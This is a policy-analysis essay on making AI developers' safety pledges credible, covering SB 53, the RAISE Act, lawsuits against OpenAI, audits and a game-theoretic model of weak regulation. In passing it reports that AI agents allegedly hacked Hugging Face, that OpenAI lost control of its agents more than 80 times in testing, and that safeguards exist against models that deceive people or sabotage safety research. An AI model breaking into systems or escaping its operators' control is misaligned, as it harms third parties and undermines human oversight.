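| Protection for staff who report breaches | Makes breaches easier to notice | California protects some staff |
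| Agreements that start once rivals join | Reduce the pressure to revise | Anthropic has a limited version |

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it and review it at least once a year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

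Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. A developer can weaken its framework today and explain why next month, so the law does little to lower *q*. It penalises a developer for breaking its framework while it is in force, or for making false or misleading statements about it. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exemption for failing to follow the framework.

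According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Even the smallest company covered takes in that much in less than 18 hours. If a promised safeguard would delay a launch by a month, a careless company might prefer to break the promise and pay the penalty. Several violations would cost more, but the law doesn't specify how to count them.

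New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same 30-day rule and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Before the March 2026 amendment, the limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Act gives private citizens no right to sue.

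New York is stricter than California about what a framework must contain. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each listed subject, whereas California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules of its own, including rules on submitting frameworks to the state.

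Congress could override both laws. The White House was urging Congress to pre-empt state AI laws in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so an agency might be able to release a developer from a state duty by writing a conflicting contract.

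Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they meet the binding duties of the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories agree to send the EU's AI Office any update to their framework within five business days of confirming it. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, so a company with sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. A developer that abandons the code must still satisfy the Act in some other way, so it gains less by leaving than a company that drops a purely voluntary pledge.

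### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that graded the Seoul signatories, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity risk. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

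OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this model could not. It admitted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

A careful company could have written an unclear rule and interpreted it honestly. But OpenAI published its clarification when it released the model, which is when the stricter reading would have been most inconvenient. If courts accept such clarifications, a developer could escape a promise without formally revising it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so outsiders could not tell whether the complaint had put OpenAI at risk of a fine.

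### Can a court punish a deceptive promise?

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In its complaint, the state also calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

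The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, not directly under SB 53. It wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI reportedly told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000.

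The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. In the worked example, that would mean taking back *V*. A careless developer that had to return the full 60 would gain nothing from a false promise, whatever the fine. In practice, a court would struggle to work out which sales came from a safety promise rather than from the quality of the model.

The lawsuit could also help outsiders notice broken promises. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho thinks the case might lead a judge to order better safeguards, or produce a fuller account of what happened as the two sides exchange evidence. A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private.

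Florida is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT and seeks up to $10,000 per violation under a law against deceptive practices, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and no court has ruled on the claims. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general warned OpenAI that it may have broken consumer-protection laws and demanded that it preserve its records. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, which could take years.

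These laws are better suited to false promises than to abandoned ones. If a company says that it may revise its framework and later does so openly, a state would probably find it hard to show that the company deceived anyone. The state would have to prove that the company never meant to keep the promise, and outsiders can't observe a company's intentions.

A court could lower *q* by ordering a company to keep a promise it had dropped. A plaintiff in Hawaii describes a similar request in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. He asks for a pause in Hawaii until OpenAI takes several steps, including restoring an earlier commitment to spend 20% of its resources on alignment and safety research. If courts granted such requests, developers would have to treat public pledges almost as contracts with everyone, and many would probably stop making them.

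### What can auditors see?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed that each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it is not legally binding, sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it.

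CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates that the companies and the White House agreed to on 3 December.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls |
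| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Anyone will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor by New Year, as with the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework. It will be harder to judge whether the auditor is any good, because the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

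An auditor makes a penalty more likely by raising the chance that outsiders discover a secret breach. If that chance rose from 30% to 80%, the expected value of a penalty of 60 would rise from 18 to 48, still less than the 60 needed. The audience also has to hear what the auditor found. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the accord's four layers of checks includes publishing the findings.

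The accord's auditors will check whether controls work as the company intended. A company with undemanding controls could pass easily, and one that weakened its pledge in November could pass an audit against the new version in December. So an auditor can help outsiders notice when a developer breaks its pledge, but can't stop the developer from revising it.

Evaluators often have little time to test models. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra before the model's release and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a standard that several evaluators have adopted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and that only a legal requirement for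 outside evaluation would change this. The EU's AI Act recommends such evaluation but doesn't require it.

Evaluators also have reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic's first embedded evaluators come from the consulting firm Accenture, which has a deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their models and access to unreleased ones give it a reason to keep the relationship cordial.

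Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company, though a partnership like Accenture's might not count as a financial interest. Reviewers can publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were good.

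Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, argues that outside testing also needs measurement standards and a duty to fix whatever the testers find. Without these, she warns, evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The FRONTIER Act, a proposal in Congress that OpenAI has backed, would make developers embed outside evaluators. California's SB 53 has no audit requirement, but state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, predicted in February that one could return under the state's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*).

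### Who has to approve a change?

A developer could make its pledge harder to drop by giving someone else in the company a veto. Suppose a board would approve half of the changes that managers want, so that *q* is 0.5. If a separate trust could also block a change, and independently approved half of them, *q* would fall to 0.25, and the strictness needed to keep careless developers out would fall from 5.5 to 3.8.

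Anthropic's board must consult the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before it approves a change to the safety policy, but it doesn't need the trustees' agreement. The Trust also has influence through the board because it elects a majority of the directors, according to Fortune's account of Anthropic's October 2026 stock market filing. The trustees can't directly hold Anthropic stock, so they have less to gain personally from a profitable change. But the directors they choose will often agree with them, so giving the Trust a veto might block few changes that the board would otherwise approve.

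Fortune also reported that the Trust's power has no end date but can be amended. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except electing those directors. If the people who want to weaken a pledge can first weaken the trust that protects it, the pledge is only as secure as the rule for amending the trust. In the example, a 40% chance that the trust loses its veto before the pledge binds would raise *q* from 0.25 to 0.35 and the required strictness to about 4.3.

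The Trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. The trustees may have agreed with the company's reasons, or objected but been unable to stop the change. Outsiders can't tell, because the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the trustees' advice. Requiring it to publish any objection would be an easy improvement. This wouldn't lower *q* directly, but it would make an unjustified change more embarrassing.

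A trust could also keep a company careful after its chief executive leaves by choosing directors who share the company's aims. But a careless company could fill a trust with its managers' friends, so having a trust is weak evidence of care. It is more informative to know who the trustees are, how they are appointed and removed, and what they can block.

### Notice before a change

A developer could promise that any weakening of its pledge will take effect only after a fixed delay. Suppose the pledge is equally likely to start binding on any date in the next two years, and a careless developer announces a change as soon as it signs. The penalty for dropping the pledge is still 10.

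| Notice required | Chance of escaping before the pledge binds | Strictness needed to keep careless developers out | Careful developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.75 | 10.5 | −45 |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 18 months | 0.25 | 3.8 | 22 |
| 24 months | 0 | 3 | 30 |

Six months' notice is too short for any pledge to separate careful developers from careless ones, while 18 months works well. Neither the two state laws nor Anthropic's policy guarantees any notice.

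Advance notice also gives the audience time to respond. An engineer could turn down a job after reading that the developer will drop a safeguard next year, and a customer could look for another supplier. The careless developer would then lose part of its reward.

A long notice period would also keep obsolete tests in force. To limit this, a developer could exempt changes that make the pledge stricter, and let an outside reviewer approve urgent replacements that are at least as demanding. It would also have to put the notice rule in something it couldn't change alone, such as a contract, because otherwise it could delete the rule and then drop a safeguard without notice.

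### Putting money at stake

An AI developer could deposit money with an outsider and lose it if it weakened its pledge, much as builders often post a bond that they forfeit if they don't finish the job. In the worked example, a bond of 50 on top of the existing penalty of 10 would deter careless developers, even if they could always revise. A careful developer would get its money back. If it could have earned 10% a year elsewhere, tying up 50 for two years would cost it about 10, leaving it with a net gain of 20 after doing the safety work. The bond is one of Quek's reducible costs, since only a developer that breaks its word loses the full amount.

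A bond would have to be very large to keep a company from abandoning its pledge. A company with sales of $12 billion a year takes in $1 billion a month. If a month's delay would lose it those sales for good, a bond of $10 million would hardly affect its decision. If the company grows quickly, a bond that is large enough today may be too small in two years. A careless company with plenty of money could also post a bond that a more careful but poorer competitor could not afford.

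If a developer posted a bond that it would forfeit for breaking its promise, somebody would have to decide whether it had broken it. If the money went to a rival, the rival would have a reason to allege a breach. If it went to a charity the developer already supported, the developer would mind losing it less. Whoever held the bond might also agree to return it for a fee, which is the problem Dewatripont and Maskin identified with paying an outsider. A bond therefore best suits a promise that is easy to check, such as publishing a test report by a given date.

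### Promises to customers and staff

A developer could write its safety framework into its customer contracts, so that weakening the framework would require each customer's consent. If 100 customers had identical contracts and each independently had a 95% chance of agreeing to a change, the chance that all of them would agree would be less than 1%. Having many customers makes the promise hard to drop for the same reason that borrowers in Dewatripont and Maskin's model find it hard to get a second loan from a new bank. But a single stubborn customer could also block a sensible change.

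Most customers would probably prefer a right to leave with a refund if the developer weakened its safeguards. That would hold back part of *V* until the developer had done the work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already reviews major contracts for consistency with the company's policy, but this gives customers no right to enforce it. Attar and colleagues' coin-toss contract might discourage customers from offering waivers, but only if the developer can't withdraw from it on its own.

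Staff are often the first to know that a company has broken a promise. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation, including failure to follow the company's own framework. Large developers must also let them report problems anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

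These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a broken promise would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill, according to the legislative analysis that records the lower fines.

Anthropic's policy lets any employee report a possible breach anonymously. In it, the company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed access to its fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, citing the need to protect sensitive information. That may still be enough readers for someone to report a serious omission. If each of 200 readers independently had a 1% chance of reporting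 it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87%. That chance would be much lower if they all worked for the same manager or feared the same consequences.

Staff can report that a company has broken its policy, but they have no breach to report once it has openly weakened the policy.

### Waiting for rivals to join

A developer could sign an agreement that takes effect only when enough rivals have signed. This would remove one of the strongest reasons for revising a pledge, because the developer would never have to keep its promise while its main competitors ignored theirs. The developers in Han and colleagues' model made such agreements in pairs.

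But a careless developer might sign because it expects the agreement to fail. Suppose there is a 25% chance that enough rivals will join, and the audience gives developers the full reward of 60 when they sign. The agreement would need a strictness of 12 to deter careless developers, since they would have only a 25% chance of having to do the work. If the audience withheld the reward until the agreement took effect, a strictness of 3 would be enough. Signatures on an agreement that is not yet in force therefore deserve little credit.

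The White House Accord could lead to something of this kind, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Rubio-Licht reports that by mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a body to test advanced models before release. Judging by the chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care, it would matter whether such a body could expel members and whether expulsion would harm them.

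### Would developers promise less?

A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise very little in it. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety. According to an analysis written for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of the bill prescribed no particular standards for developers' plans. A company could write that it "considers appropriate safeguards" for each risk, and almost nothing it did would break that promise.

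Careful developers would also have a reason to make vague pledges. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of companies that deliberately ignore a precise pledge, but also wrongly accuses 10% of those that keep it. If the penalty is 75, a careful developer that makes a precise pledge faces an expected penalty of 7.5. If the audience rewards a vague pledge equally, the careful developer will choose the vague one.

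But precise wording costs careless developers far more. A careless developer that signed a precise pledge of strictness 3 and ignored it would lose 60 on average, as much as the work would cost it. If the audience gave its reward of 60 only for precise pledges, the careless developer would gain nothing by signing, while the careful one would net 22.5 after paying for the work. Legal penalties can therefore make precise wording informative, as long as somebody in the audience can tell it from vague wording and rewards precision.

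It is too early to know which effect is stronger. Five companies expanded their frameworks as the new laws approached, which is the opposite of what this worry predicts. But a longer framework can still contain weaker promises, and no one had been fined yet.

Developers can also keep their firmer promises out of the legal document. Keeping a separate document for legal duties, as Anthropic does, might make it harder for the state to fine the company for departing from its voluntary policy. SB 53 still applies to that policy, though, because it also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them.

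Legislators could reduce the problem by setting a minimum for what developers must promise. New York's requirement for detail is a small step, and its new office could add to it. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. A minimum would make the public safer, but pledges would reveal less about which developers are careful, since careless ones would have to meet it too.

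### When a weak minimum backfires

A minimum that is too low, or that applies to the wrong company, can also reduce safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that builds a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it for users such as hospitals. The general developer first chooses how much to invest in performance and safety. The specialist sees these choices and can add more of each. They then share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the general model, the finished product or both.

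This simplified version uses made-up numbers and leaves out performance. Each point of safety in the finished product brings in 1 unit of revenue, which the two companies split equally. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds (*x* points cost *x*²/200), so without regulation each stops at 50 points.

| Minimum safety required | General developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Profit of general developer / specialist |
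|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 | 37.5 / 37.5 |
| 90 for the finished product | 0 | 90 | 90 | 45 / 4.5 |
| 70 for the general model | 70 | 50 | 120 | 35.5 / 47.5 |
| 70 for the general model and 140 for the finished product | 70 | 70 | 140 | 45.5 / 45.5 |

When the regulator requires a safety level of 90 for the finished product, the general developer knows that the specialist must reach 90 regardless. It therefore invests nothing in safety, and the product ends up less safe than it would be without the rule. In this example, any minimum between 75 and 100 has this effect. If the regulator sets high enough requirements for both companies, each can invest more without worrying that the other will do less, and both earn more than they would without regulation.

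Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum will backfire whenever costs have this squared form and the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. A minimum can backfire when it applies to the specialist or to both companies, but not when it applies only to the general developer.

The model assumes that everyone can measure safety and that penalties are strict enough to make companies comply or leave the market. It leaves out hidden differences between developers and vague promises, so it doesn't show that SB 53 will make frameworks vaguer. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also apply to general developers, and in the model a minimum alone doesn't backfire when it applies to them.

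The danger would be greater if governments regulated only the hospitals and banks that use AI. A developer of general-purpose AI could then weaken its pledge and leave the safety work to its customers. Customers could do some of this work, such as checking medical advice, but they could not protect the developer's original model from theft.
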